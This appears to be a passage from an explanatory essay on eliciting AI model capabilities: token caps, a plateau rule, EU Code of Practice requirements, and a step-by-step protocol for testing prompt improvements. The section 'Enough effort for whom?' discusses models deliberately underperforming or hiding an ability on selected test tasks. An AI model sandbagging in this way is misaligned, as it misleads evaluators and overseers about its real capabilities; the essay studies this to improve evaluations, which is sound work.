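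The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely among the six models. The models could also submit up to 999 answers in each run, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone with a real question usually has nobody to confirm the answer, so the smaller figure is closer to ordinary use, though it still includes correct answers that the model later abandoned.

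Newer models gained more from large token budgets, so a fixed cap underestimates their ability by more. On its hacking tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the best models' time horizon at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. This is the measure METR used on Sol, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. A cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in step with the time a person would take.

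A token cap can also change which prompt scores highest. A prompt that tells an agent to check every step uses more tokens, so it may score worse than a prompt without that instruction under a low cap and better under a high one. An evaluator who compares prompts at a single cap learns only which is best at that cap.

McFadyen and colleagues need a rule for when a curve has flattened. They take the score y at the cap and at half the cap, and calculate

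g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens at the current rate. If g is below one percentage point, they count the curve as having reached a plateau. They call this a descriptive convention, and it needs to be treated as one. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one extra success in the second half of the budget gives g = 0.7, a plateau, and two give 1.3, no plateau. On FrontierMath they used only 12 problems, so a single late success gives about 5.5.

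AISI has changed its practice in response. It now tests models at several budgets and reports the scores as a curve. It is also trying to define the smallest budget that is still informative, by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget increases.

### Enough effort for whom?

Redwood Research judges whether an elicitation budget is enough for particular people and a particular use, because no budget is enough in the abstract. Its account of when elicitation bounds risk separates two purposes. One is to bound what people could get out of a model, which is the purpose of the comparison described earlier between a test team and the attackers it stands in for. The other is to bound what the model might do by itself in real use if it performed worse in the test than it could.

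For this second job, prompting can be enough if evaluators start from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to assist with any request, and three claims hold. The evaluators have listed all the plausible ways the model might underperform, the helpful-only training has removed most of them, and there is reason to think the rest are unlikely. A general reluctance to do harmful tasks would probably show up during that training and disappear, but deliberate underperformance on a few important tests might not.

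If evaluators can't rule out that a model is hiding an ability, they have to fine-tune it on that ability. Redwood Research explains how this can fail too. A developer with ten dangerous tasks might train the model on five and test it on the other five, but the model could be hiding its ability on just one of the tasks used for testing. Training on human demonstrations can also make a model worse if its own best strategy differs from a human's. In one test of AI research skills, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did.

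The argument covers only a fixed model in a fixed setting. When better methods appear, the evaluators have to test again. The insurance company has a much easier task than a developer worried about sabotage, since it needs to bound only what its own staff could achieve. But its result will also go out of date when someone releases a better optimiser.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, contains a similar idea. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter applies only to developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The chapter commits signatories to using at least the state of the art in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

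Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code of Practice as requiring developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both what potential misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. Its examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding and more computing at test time. The International Network's guide notes that the code's third appendix also requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid beyond the test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, and developers may show compliance in ways other than following the code.

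By this standard, a developer assessing the risk from Astra couldn't treat 62.7% as the model's limit. The adapter uses documented features that any paying developer can switch on, so a misuser could too.

### A protocol for the insurance company

These sources agree on enough to build one procedure. Suppose the company has 2,500 newly labelled letters and wants to know whether its 68% prompt is worth more work.

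1. The staff write down what they will allow and what they will spend before they start. They allow any fixed text of up to 2,000 tokens, with one model version, one attempt per letter and no fine-tuning. The budget is 400 new prompts from two optimisers and a clerk, over two weeks. They also write down any later change to the plan. ARC Prize's policy caps an evaluation at $10,000 per run, yet every Astra run in its table cost more than $17,000, and a reader of the policy would want to know why.

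2. They split the letters. They use 1,000 to write and choose prompts and 500 to follow progress, and nobody looks at the last 1,000 until the end. The size of the final set follows from the smallest gain they care about.

3. They test the search on an ability they know is there. Researchers plant one with a password-locked model, but the company can do something cheaper. The clerk knows five rules that each raise the score when added to the plain prompt. The staff leave them out and see whether the search rediscovers them. If it finds four of the five, that suggests a search with roughly an 80% chance of finding an improvement of this kind, though five rules give only a rough estimate.

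4. They repeat the search from different starting prompts and score the leading prompts several times, because answers vary between runs. McFadyen and colleagues credit a model with a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five runs. A fluke with a 10% chance per run would pass a rule of one success in five 41% of the time, and this stricter rule only 8% of the time.

5. They plot the leading prompt's score on the 500 progress letters after 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 prompts. They also rerun the leader with a higher limit on output, in case the limit is what holds it back. The one-point convention for a plateau is no use here. It would require them to detect a difference of 0.3 points between 200 and 400 prompts, which would take more than 40,000 letters.

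6. They read the failures on the development letters and fix any bugs for every prompt, old and new. Then they score the old prompt and the new leader once on the 1,000 untouched letters.

Suppose the new prompt gets five more letters right than the old one, a gain of 0.5 points. If the two prompts disagree on 10% of the letters, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the true gain is probably no more than 2.5 points. The staff can then write: "With this model version, one attempt per letter and prompts of up to 2,000 tokens, we tried 400 new prompts over two weeks and found no gain above 2.5 points."

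The general form is "no gain above x found with budget B", and readers can check each part. Someone with ten times the budget can see that the claim doesn't apply to them. The positive control shows how strong the evidence is against a larger gain. If the staff began with a 50% belief that some allowed prompt would gain more than 2.5 points, and their search had an 80% chance of finding such a prompt, then finding none should lower their belief to about 17%. If the search had rediscovered none of the clerk's five rules, the claim would still be true, but the manager should ignore it.
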